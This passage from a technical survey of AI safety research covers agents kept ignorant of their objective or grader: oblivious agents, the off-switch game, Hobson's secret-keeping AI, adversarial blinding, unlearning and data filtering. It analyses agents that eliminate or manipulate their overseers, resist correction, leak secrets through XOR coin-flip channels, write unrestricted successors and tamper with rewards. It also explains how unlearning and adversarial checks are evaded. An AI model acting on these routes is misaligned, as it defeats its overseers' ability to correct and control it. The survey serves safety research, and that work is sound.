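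### Silencing or persuading the overseers

Garcia applies his reasoning about deception to what he calls state space pruning, in which an agent prevents the world from reaching states that would lower its utility. His example is an agent that eliminates everyone who can press its stop button. Removing the overseers can yield very different utility from a deception, because it protects every later misdeed, while a deception may hide only one.

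Suppose success would let the agent gain 8 extra points on each of its next 100 decisions, while failure would bring a correction and a return to compliance. If the penalty of 100 applies only once, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 100/(100 + 800), or about 0.11. If the penalty applies again in every later state, the losses accumulate too, and the threshold is about 0.93. The second reading fits the formula better, because the agent's knowledge is part of the utility of every state it reaches. Garcia's inequalities compare only single destinations, so they do not show which reading he intends.

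The penalty also gives the agent a new reason to interfere. A standard agent resists correction because correction would lower its score, but an oblivious agent would also incur the penalty, even if it has behaved well. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken correction and a penalty of 100 points, it expects to lose 5 points, so it would sacrifice up to 5 points of hidden score to get rid of the people who might correct it. A larger penalty strengthens this motive.

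Garcia concedes that the agent's best strategy may be to change its designers' intentions. If it persuades them to welcome the disapproved state, it collects 10 points without deceiving anyone about what it has done, and nobody corrects it. Let q be the chance that persuasion works. If failure carries no penalty, an attempt has an expected value of 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q, which beats compliance for any q above zero. The designers could penalize failure by correcting attempts to persuade them, but they would have to distinguish manipulation from useful advice. Garcia calls this threat more subtle than deception and leaves it to further work.

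Garcia is more optimistic about groups of oblivious agents. If one agent expects another's action to displease the designers, it will either block the action or conclude that the other agent understands the designers better. Either way, he argues, the agents learn from each other and improve their estimates of what the designers intend. This could correct mistakes that the agents make independently. But agents with similar training may make the same mistakes, and agents that all lose by being corrected share an interest in avoiding correction. Garcia does not model how the estimates would change over time.

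### Good's theorem and the price of knowledge

An agent that avoids knowledge is at odds with a well-known result in decision theory. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931.

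Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bettor who can win or lose $1 on a horse and can hear a free tip first. Suppose the horse is as likely to win as to lose, so betting without the tip gains nothing on average. The tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins 80 per cent of the time after that forecast and 20 per cent after the opposite one. By betting only after a favourable tip, the bettor expects to gain 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30. If the tips were worthless, the bettor could ignore them and be no worse off.

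The proof generalises this. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the possible observations, and so gets the maximum of an average:

max over acts of Σ P(observation) × EU(act | observation).

Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each observation, and so gets the average of the maxima:

Σ P(observation) × max over acts of EU(act | observation).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. It is larger if the observation might change which act is best.

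"Free" means that the observation involves nothing the agent counts as a cost. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes that making the observation does not change the outcomes of the available acts. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he has already lit it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the reader rationally declines to look at it even though it is free.

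The oblivious agent is in the same position as this reader, because knowing u′ makes every outcome worse for it. Good's theorem therefore does not show that the agent is irrational. Even a small penalty can make the refusal rational, because an agent that can already query the black box would gain little from knowing the function's code.

The theorem still applies to whatever the agent can learn without penalty. If the agent can learn about its designers without penalty, it has good reason to study them, whether to please or deceive them.

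### An agent that benefits from correction

If an agent can estimate its designers' intentions well enough to avoid their objections, the designers could make those intentions its goal directly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses such an agent. A robot is designed to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain how much utility, U, a proposed action would bring. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0.

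The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0. They compare this to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at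 once (Δ = 8). If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is more confident that Alice would approve and has less to gain from asking, which is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once.

Rob gains from Alice's veto because it prevents an action that Rob would not want either. The oblivious agent's hidden score stays the same whatever its designers think, so it can never learn from their objections that its aim is wrong. It treats the designers as a hazard that occurs with probability P(s) and causes a loss of k. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that treats the human's decision as a random event unrelated to U. Such a robot never gains by waiting instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

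The result for Rob depends on strong assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of the human's preferences defers only if the human is perfectly rational, and they note that a self-driving car should not give a toddler an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Even with a perfectly rational human, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, and adding limited communication between them can make the AI defer less.

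Small errors in a person's answers can be enough to stop an agent from deferring. In the example where Rob expects a utility between −10 and 90, Neth supposes that Alice's answer sometimes misrepresents what she wants. If this happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself, so an agent can want to learn without being willing to defer. Neth also argues that agents may rationally refuse even free information if they give special weight to the worst outcomes, use imprecise probabilities, or doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly. He worries too that Rob might gain by changing Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, so the off-switch game does not remove the problem of persuasion either.

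Both designs give the agent weaker incentives as it learns. Rob gains less from asking as it becomes more certain, and the oblivious agent has less to lose as it discovers more of u′. If Rob has learned Alice's preferences correctly, it will book what she wants anyway, whereas an oblivious agent that has learned all of u′ is left pursuing a flawed proxy. But if Rob is confident and wrong, it will treat Alice's objection as a mistake and overrule her. Neth concludes that designers who cannot write down the right reward function would instead have to give Rob the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

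## A policy that reveals nothing about a secret

In a January 2021 LessWrong post labelled as a rough draft, Donald Hobson proposed a "secret keeping AI", which may know a secret but must not reveal it through its actions. This is nearly the reverse of the oblivious agent, which is supposed to act on its hidden utility function without knowing it.

### Worlds, policies and secrets

Hobson starts with a set W of possible worlds, a set of actions, a prior probability for each world, and a utility U(w, a) for taking action a in world w. A policy P gives, for each world, a probability distribution over actions. Hobson discards policies that are physically impossible because they require the agent to act on information it does not have. The designer then discards every remaining policy that fails some further test, and the agent follows the one left with the highest expected utility.

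For a secret-keeping agent, a function s(w) picks out the secret in each world, such as a computer password. The agent's actions must have zero mutual information with s(w), so each action must be equally probable whatever the secret is. The agent therefore cannot use the password, and if its owner probably chose the dog's name as the password, the agent cannot call the dog by name either. Hobson also suggests much larger secrets, such as a detailed understanding of network protocols, which would prevent the agent from hacking, or an understanding of human psychology, which would prevent it from brainwashing people.

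The post does not apply the idea to the agent's own objective, but its definitions allow this. Suppose the secret is the starting value of θ_rock, which the diamond-pushing robot can see, and the grid layout is always the same. If +1 and −1 are equally likely under the robot's prior, a rock is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 under a policy that treats both cases alike. The robot then ignores rocks, provided it does not change the parameter. If the prior gives −1 a probability of 0.9, a rock is worth −0.8, and the robot keeps rocks out even when it can see that the parameter is +1, because it acts on the value it would have expected before looking.

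### The formula does not match its gloss

Hobson writes the test as a formula:

E_W[U(w, P(w)) | s(w) = t] is the same for every t.

The post explains this as zero mutual information between the agent's actions and the secret. However, the formula constrains expected utility, not actions, and neither condition implies the other.

Suppose the secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and utility is always zero. An agent that announces the bit has an expected utility of zero for both values, so it satisfies the formula while revealing the whole secret. The formula can also exclude harmless policies. If utility equals the secret bit regardless of what the agent does, an agent that does nothing reveals nothing, but its expected utility is 0 when the bit is 0 and 1 when the bit is 1. Every other policy fails in the same way, so the formula permits no policy in this case.

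Removing U corrects the slip. The condition is then that E_W[P(w) | s(w) = t] is the same for every t, so the average distribution over actions does not depend on the secret. This is equivalent to zero mutual information, and all of Hobson's examples rely on it.

### The burglar and the prior

Hobson's next example is a door with a three-digit combination. In every world in W, a burglar tries the numbers from 0 to 500 in order and gives up if none works. He gets in for 501 of the 1,000 possible combinations, so his presence in the house shows that the combination is 500 or lower. That is about one of the combination's roughly ten bits of information, but the condition forbids the agent to reveal even this much. The agent may call the police every night or never, but not only when the burglar is inside.

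The restriction disappears if the prior also includes worlds in which the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501. If the two kinds of burglar are equally likely, a burglar gets in half the time whatever the combination is, so the agent may respond to him. Whether the agent can report a burglary therefore depends on which burglars its designers put in the prior. The prior can also make the agent useless in less obvious ways. Hobson imagines that the secret is the design of a superweapon and that most worlds in W are flatlands with different physics. The agent then could not show any knowledge of ordinary physics, because this would reveal that it is not in a flatland, which is information about the weapon.

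Hobson avoids these problems by generating the secret with a quantum random number and making every value equally likely under the prior. The secret is then correlated only with whatever people change because of it. This would work well for a password but is much less useful for an objective, because a randomly drawn θ_rock would not express what the designers want. A parameter that did express it would be correlated with their instructions and complaints, so the agent would have to act as if it had heard none of them.

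### Publishing the secret with a coin flip

Zero mutual information protects the secret only from someone who shares the agent's prior and sees nothing except its actions. In a later addition to the post, Hobson describes how an agent could exploit this. Suppose the agent watches a public coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. It writes down 0 if the flip matches one bit of the password and 1 if it differs, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). The written bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the password is, so it carries no information about the password by itself. But anyone who saw the coin can recover the password bit. The agent can repeat this for every bit, as long as it never writes down the flips.

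Hobson adds that feeding random bits to any secret-keeping agent and XORing its output with the same bits would turn it into an ordinary agent. The agent would scramble its chosen action with the bits, and the XOR would unscramble it.

Computer security researchers had encountered this arrangement three decades earlier. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts a 1990 example by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a machine gives a random bit x to a user with access to secrets, receives a bit y from the user, and shows x XOR y to an outsider. The outsider cannot work out y. But the user sees x before choosing y, so the user can send a 0 by entering x, or a 1 by entering the opposite bit. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* points out that what a user types can be completely unrelated to the message the user wants to send, so protecting the input is not enough.

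Hobson's remedy for the burglar has the same weakness. The direction of the burglar's search acts as the coin, and whether he gets in is the XOR of that direction and the half of the range that contains the combination. A neighbour who knows that the burglar started from 0 can infer from a call to the police that the combination is 500 or lower.

An agent can also produce this pattern without trying to communicate. Suppose the diamond-pushing robot stands in a corridor with a rock at one end, and the rock is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot walks towards the rock if θ_rock is +1 and away from it if θ_rock is −1. It goes left half the time for either value, so its action has zero mutual information with the parameter, even though the robot uses the parameter to choose its direction. Anyone who can see the rock can infer the parameter from a single step. Requiring zero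 mutual information between action and parameter therefore places very little restriction on an agent with a secret objective in a varied world.

### Conditioning on what the observer knows

The post ends by suggesting a stronger condition, that the agent's output carry no information about the secret even given an arbitrary function of the input. This blocks the coin trick, because when the function returns the coin flip, the agent's note reveals the password and the policy fails.

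The requirement also blocks nearly all other behavior. Suppose the agent has seen a secret bit and carries an umbrella only when it rains. Rain has probability one half and is unrelated to the secret. If the function returns the XOR of the secret and the weather, its value and the umbrella together reveal the secret, so the agent may not respond to rain.

This problem arises for any two inputs that give different odds on the secret. Given the value of a function that reports only whether the input was one of those two, any difference in the agent's behaviour between them would carry information about the secret, so the agent must behave identically on both. Two inputs that give the same odds must also produce identical behaviour, because each has to match a third input that gives different odds. An agent that can receive any evidence about the secret would therefore have to ignore all its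 inputs, while an agent that never receives any would be unrestricted.

Wittbold and Johnson's own answer, nondeducibility on strategies, is also too strong for this purpose. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) defines it as requiring that the outsider's possible views be the same whichever strategy the privileged user follows. An agent in the privileged user's place could therefore do nothing that an outsider would notice.

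A more workable condition divides the input into a secret part and a public part. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes non-interference, a popular security policy of this kind for programs that take both sorts of input and produce a public output. Changing the secret input must not change the output if the public input stays the same. If the coin and the weather are public, this condition forbids the coded note and permits the umbrella. It also lets the agent report the burglar, because someone who already knows about the burglar learns nothing more about the combination from the call.

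A drawback is that the agent may now use anything it can infer from public facts. If the dog's name is public, the agent may call the dog, but it may also try the name as a password. The designers must also list as public everything an observer might know, since any random event they leave out can serve as the coin.

### Training agents to keep secrets

Researchers have trained policies to meet approximate versions of these conditions. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, subtract from the agent's reward a penalty for the mutual information between its action and a sensitive variable at each step. They explain that leaving the variable out of the agent's input is not enough, because other variables may serve as proxies for it, as a postcode can for race.

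In the first experiment, an assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps. It chooses among four mirror sites, and the one that matches the owner's address is fastest. It can also spend one step buying a VPN, after which every mirror works almost as well. Without the penalty, the assistant always chose the matching mirror, and its actions revealed 1.38 units of information about the address, just short of the 1.39 that would identify it completely. With the penalty, it bought the VPN first and then always used the same mirror, which reduced the information to 0.0047 units. Its total reward was about 8.1, the highest possible under the constraint. A method that hides information by adding random noise revealed more information, 0.11 units, and achieved a lower reward, 7.5.

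The experiment shows that an agent can plan ahead so that it no longer needs the secret. A second experiment is less reassuring. The agent had to keep a drifting particle near a point while hiding one of the particle's coordinates, and a second network estimated the leak by assuming that the coordinate followed a bell curve. The estimate fell to zero because training had removed the information that this network could detect, but the true leak, measured without the bell-curve assumption, grew at later steps.

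Cundy and Ermon also consider observers who see more than one action. For an observer who sees every action and every non-sensitive variable, the quantity to limit is the information that all of these together carry about the secret. This measure would detect the coin trick, provided the coin is among the variables. But it equals the information in the non-sensitive variables plus whatever the actions add, so it would penalize the agent for the burglar's presence even if the agent did nothing. An agent trained to limit this quantity would have a reason to change its surroundings so that they revealed less about the secret.

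*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a secret objective, because the secret is the agent's goal. Alice knows which goal earns reward in the current episode, and Bob must infer it by watching her. Training penalises the information that Alice's actions give about the goal to someone who knows her state, which closes the loophole in the corridor example. Strouse and colleagues show that this information equals the average divergence between Alice's policy for her goal and a "base policy" that averages over all goals. The information is zero only if the two policies are identical in every state she visits. Bob then cannot guess the goal from her actions better than chance, but Alice is no longer pursuing that goal in particular.

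An agent can keep its goal partly secret. Alice can follow the part of the route that several goals share and turn off only at the end, and Strouse and colleagues cite a result by Tsitsiklis and Xu that an agent can become less predictable by moving towards its goal more slowly. But if an observer sees the agent's situation, the agent can keep its objective completely secret only if the objective has no influence on its behaviour.

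### Successors and other acts that reveal nothing

Hobson notes that the design is not stable under self-modification. Suppose a locker contains something worth 10 to the agent, each of 1,000 combinations is equally likely, and the lock allows one attempt. The agent has seen the combination but may not use it, so its best option is a fixed guess, which has an expected value of 0.01. It could instead write a successor with no restriction and no memory of the combination, and give it a camera pointed at the lock. The successor's code is the same whatever the combination is, so writing it reveals nothing. The successor then watches the owner open the locker, learns the combination and uses it. The agent would give up as much as 9.99 in utility to do this. Hobson makes an exception for secrets about programming, because the agent might need them to write the successor.

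Designers could count a successor's actions as the agent's own, but they would need to recognise successors. That could be hard with a short program that records whatever the owner types and posts it online, because the program is hardly an agent and its code is the same for every password.

*Restrictions that are hard to hack*, an earlier post, tries to use uninformativeness as a sign of good behaviour. In its example, a child has to play quietly and knows that a parent will look in at midnight. A child who plays quietly all evening reveals little about the check, unlike one who goes quiet for only two minutes around midnight. The post therefore proposes asking an AI to build a subagent whose evidence and motivation reveal as little as possible about the restriction it faces. But the post acknowledges that blowing up the planet would also be completely uninformative, and its author later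 judged that the approach had little potential.

Reward tampering can also be uninformative. The diamond-pushing robot can visit the user, which sets θ_rock to −1, and then step once on the parameter tile, which flips it to +1. It can then push rocks into the goal area. These moves are the same whatever the starting value of θ_rock, so they reveal nothing about the secret. Hobson's condition permits this plan, and the robot has good reason to prefer it to ignoring rocks because each rock now earns a point.

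### Not acting on a fact and not knowing it

A secret-keeping agent may hold a perfect copy of the secret and reason about it freely. The oblivious agent must not learn u′, but its choices may reveal u′ to observers. A designer would gain little by applying both designs to the same function, because an agent whose behaviour is independent of u′ in every situation is not using u′.

*Controlling the amount of logical information available to an agent* proposes a third approach, limiting what the agent can think about. An overseer estimates how much the agent's beliefs about a human would change if it learned the result of a computation, and forbids the computation if the change would be too large. Hobson's agent needs no such supervision, and its knowledge can help it keep the secret. Cundy and Ermon argue that an agent aware of a sensitive fact may earn more reward under the same privacy limit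 than an unaware one, because it can act to make the fact unimportant.

A restriction on action is also easier to test. A designer can run the agent many times with different passwords, keep everything else fixed, and compare what it does. A test for ignorance has to establish what the agent could work out from its memory. But ignorance gives better protection if the restriction fails, because the agent would still have to find out the password before it could use it.

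## Keeping facts about the grader out of a trained model

A developer can try to make a model that lacks knowledge of its grader, whereas Hobson forbids a model to act on what it knows. A coding model that does not know that its grader runs a fixed list of tests cannot plan to pass those tests and leave the rest of the program broken. The developer can either train the model to discard such facts or keep them out of its training data. Both approaches are meant to remove the knowledge a model needs for what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

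### Adversarial blinding

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues briefly suggested "adversarial blinding" as a defence against reward hacking. Training would make it impossible for an agent to understand some part of its environment, or would penalise the agent's mutual information with that part. An agent blinded to how its reward is generated would find the reward hard to hack. The paper calls this "cross-validation for agents". In cross-validation, a statistician tests a model on data kept back during fitting. Similarly, a blinded agent could not fit its behaviour to a scoring process it knew nothing about.

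The paragraph gives no formula, but adversarial training of this kind has a standard form. An encoder E turns each input x into an internal state, h = E(x). A task component C uses h to produce an output, which training compares with the correct output y. An adversary A also receives h and tries to guess the forbidden variable z. The adversary trains to guess well, while E and C train to do the task and make the adversary guess badly:

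minimise over E and C: L_task(C(h), y) − λ × [minimum over A of L_adv(A(h), z)].

L_task is the average error on the task, L_adv is the adversary's average error, and λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up to hide z.

If the adversary's error is its average surprise at z in bits, and A can be any function, the lowest possible error is H(z | h), the uncertainty about z that remains after seeing h. The mutual information between h and z is H(z) − H(z | h), where H(z) is the uncertainty before seeing h. Training cannot change H(z), so raising the lowest possible error by one bit lowers the mutual information by one bit. If z is a fair coin flip, H(z) is 1 bit, so a lowest possible error of 0.2 bits means that h contains 0.8 bits of information about z, and one of 1 bit means that h contains none.

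Real adversaries are networks of limited size that train for a limited time, so their error may be well above H(z | h). Subtracting it from H(z) then gives only a lower bound on the leak. Suppose z is 1 when the grader reads a whole program and 0 when it checks only the output. The internal state contains two features, a and b, which are independent fair coin flips, and z is their parity, which is 1 exactly when they differ. A linear adversary computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. Putting weight on a improves the prediction when b has one value and worsens it when b has the other, so training leads to zero weights and a prediction of one half every time. The adversary's error is a full bit, which suggests that the state contains no information about z, but the model's later layers can determine z exactly by comparing a with b. A larger adversary could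 also make that comparison, but the encoder could then use the parity of twenty features.

Leaks also occur without such a contrived code. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), researchers trained text encoders to hide attributes of the writers. After 50 rounds of training, one adversary guessed correctly 49.0 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A new attacker with the same architecture and data then reached 56.0 per cent. Training had removed some of the information, but a small leak remained that the original adversary had missed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that training can even favour a leak. If the forbidden variable matches the correct answer in the hardest cases, an encoder that keeps information about it can do the task better while the adversary's accuracy stays the same.

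Concept erasure applies the same idea to a model's internal states after training. Linear methods find the directions that encode a variable and project them out, sometimes with a proof that no linear predictor can recover it. Nonlinear predictors can still recover it, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), and earlier attempts to train nonlinear adversaries often gave incomplete erasure and unstable training. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the nonlinear case largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a method that guards against nonlinear adversaries, and tracks how much useful information is lost as erasure proceeds. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. This is encouraging for large models, although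 the erased attributes were social and demographic, not facts about a scoring process.

Adversarial blinding also requires the forbidden variable to vary. If the same grader scores every training example, z never changes, so H(z) is zero and there is nothing to penalise, even if the model has stored the fact in its weights. A comment under Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises this problem for facts about people, since nobody can repeat the whole training process in worlds where humans are different. The developer could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people, but the adversary might learn the answers itself rather than read them from the model. If the developer limits the adversary's training or computing power to prevent this, the model may be able to hide the information from it. Graders are easier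 to vary than people, so a developer could use several and blind the model to which one is scoring, though the model could still learn what they have in common.

A model that knows nothing about its grader can still discover a reward hack by accident. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and might close its eyes to get it. A robot that does not know how its camera affects its reward cannot plan this, but if it closes its eyes by chance during training, the reward will reinforce the habit. Without that knowledge, the robot would also lack a good reason to wipe the lens.

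### Hiding people from the model

Christiano's post concerns a model trained to answer questions using answers people have approved. It might learn the intended policy of answering honestly, or what he calls the instrumental policy of predicting what a human would say or otherwise gaming the training objective. Suppose people label 1,000 camera images by whether a diamond is in the goal area, and a fake diamond fools them ten times. A model that knows the truth and reports it matches 990 labels, while one that predicts the labellers matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours prediction unless prediction is harder to learn. Hiding facts about people and the training process is meant to make prediction harder to learn.

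A model can reach the instrumental policy by reusing a model of humans that it already has, which it couldn't do if it knew nothing about humans. But Christiano thinks some knowledge of humans will inevitably leak in in practice, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Prediction uses this knowledge even though honest answering may not, so training could produce something between the two policies. He allows that moderate leakage might be harmless but says it would make him quite uncomfortable.

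The model could also use its observations to learn how to translate its own representation of the world into the humans'. Hiding information does not prevent this, because the model can infer what people believe from the training answers. In the example, all ten wrong labels are on images with a fake diamond in view, so the model can infer that the labellers see only the camera image. The developer cannot withhold these answers, because they are the training signal.

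Christiano's more general worry is that the method relies on "security through obscurity", since it would have to keep a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He compares hiding facts about people to hiding the details of a cryptographic protocol. He sometimes hopes instead to make the training process too complex for the instrumental policy to reason about, by including additional machine-learning systems in it. He compares that approach to hiding a secret key, or to assuming that the defender has more computing power.

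A good protocol for encrypting messages stays secure even when everyone knows it, as long as the key stays secret. The key can be random, and the defender can replace it. A randomised audit works similarly. A model may know that experts recheck 5 per cent of its answers and exactly how they do it, but if each audit uses a fresh random sample, the model can't tell from this which answers are safe to falsify. How people reason is much more like the protocol than the key, because no developer can replace it after a leak.

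Christiano concludes that hiding information probably isn't a good way to avoid the instrumental policy. He strongly prefers methods that work even if the model understands people and the training process well. He concedes that hiding information defeats the specific arguments he gave in two earlier posts for why the problem is hard, and says he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

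### The argument over human models

*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Kumar and Garrabrant that Christiano cites, makes a broader case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people. They use "human models" to mean models of what people say they want, approve of or do, as well as imitations of human thinking. They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate outcomes, such as looking at a design and approving it. A system that models people learns about these procedures and may satisfy them instead of the actual preferences.

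Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system, with people inspecting each design before anything is built. Suppose the AI produces 100 designs, of which 50 are good, and all the good ones look good. If the AI knows nothing about people, perhaps 5 of the bad designs also look good, so 50 of the 55 designs that pass inspection are good, or about 91 per cent. If the AI shapes its designs to win approval and 40 of the bad ones look good, only 50 of the 90 that pass are good, or about 56 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. They admit that keeping the AI ignorant of people does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep rejecting bad-looking designs and debugging the AI will gradually select for versions that fool them. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts between versions of the AI, not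 within its search for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that coding mistakes are more dangerous in a system that models people. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, the result is worse when the objective is human welfare than when it is solving puzzles. Researchers made this error while fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. A code change reversed the reward, and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters were told to score lowest. A system with an accurate model of people is also close to one that manipulates them, and others could extort the system by threatening what people value. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a being that can suffer.

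Their essay acknowledges that such systems would be hard to use, because someone would have to turn a vague human wish into a precise task that makes no reference to people. Even abstract tasks reveal something about people, since a puzzle contains information about its designer. They do not consider their arguments decisive and mainly ask for more practical work on a neglected option.

One critic replied that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt, and that picking out the right behaviour in a complex domain takes a great many bits. A system without those bits will be less useful, so developers would choose it only if they coordinated closely or one were far ahead of the rest. Critics also argue that avoiding human models would rule out having people supervise a system's reasoning as a safeguard, because the system will learn about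 them from the supervision. Defenders answered that the aim is to avoid specific hazards such as manipulation, which doesn't require removing every trace of humanity. The two sides agree on some practical steps, such as directing AI towards physics and engineering before sales and marketing.

Language models are a hard case for this programme because they learn from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to model people. For language models, it is more practical to ask whether a developer can remove a particular body of knowledge and keep the rest.

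### Unlearning rarely lasts

Machine unlearning tries to remove such knowledge after training. One leading method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal representations of the unwanted topic while preserving its representations of others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports attacks on models that had unlearned material covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model this material, so the knowledge must still have been there. Another attack altered the model's internal activations without changing its weights, and raised accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

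Tests that use related examples are harder to interpret. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had unlearned a set of facts recovered much of the rest after retraining on 10 or 30 per cent of them. Most unlearned models recovered some of the target knowledge even after retraining on harmless data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that some tests put information into a model and then count it as evidence that unlearning failed. This objection applies less to recovery after retraining on harmless data.

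In some experiments, unlearning has at least partly survived retraining. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining attack. The attack reversed only the unlearning that occurred after disruption to general performance had reached 0.1 per cent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is fragile when it mainly changes the dominant patterns in a model's representations, which retraining easily restores. It reports less recovery when unlearning targets the minor patterns.

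None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood retraining, but a developer who controlled the weights could regain some of the effect with little computation by reapplying the same update. A developer trying to hide facts about a grader does control the weights during training, and could repeat the erasure as the model relearns those facts.

### Filtering lasts longer

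Removing the relevant text before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of key terms in dual-use biology. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

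O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, for up to 10,000 steps, to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading safeguard added after training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that an attacker's main difficulty may be obtaining good data.

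Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to regain normal performance as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, while a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

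The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A linear classifier applied to their internal states separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one applied to an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank with scale. It had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models distinguish text they trained on from text they did not. With further training, the models also learned to refuse medical questions. A model could therefore lack the details of its grader and still learn to behave differently when the grader comes up.

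Suppressing the unwanted subject throughout training may add to the protection that document filtering provides. *DETER* (2026) reports that combining the two made models of up to 1 billion parameters harder to retrain. But the amount of information in a model's weights does not determine how long the model stays ignorant. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) observes that a model trained without a sample of harmful data has zero mutual information with it, provided the harmless data were drawn independently, but the harmless data may still teach much of what the harmful task requires. In one experiment, rewriting part of a model's weights without changing its outputs was enough to reverse which of two models learned the excluded material more slowly over 293 training updates.

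These experiments test how well a model stays ignorant when an outsider gathers data and retrains it. When the hidden facts are about the grader, reinforcement learning itself supplies both the data and the retraining, because the scores that the model has to learn from also carry information about the grader. The 300 million tokens of resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured therefore do not indicate how long a model would remain ignorant of its own grader.

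A model can also use facts that were missing from its training if they appear in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models passages that contained the answers. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail these questions, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Similarly, a coding agent can find out about its tests by opening the file that contains them, even if it learned nothing about them in training.

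### Inferring what the data leave out

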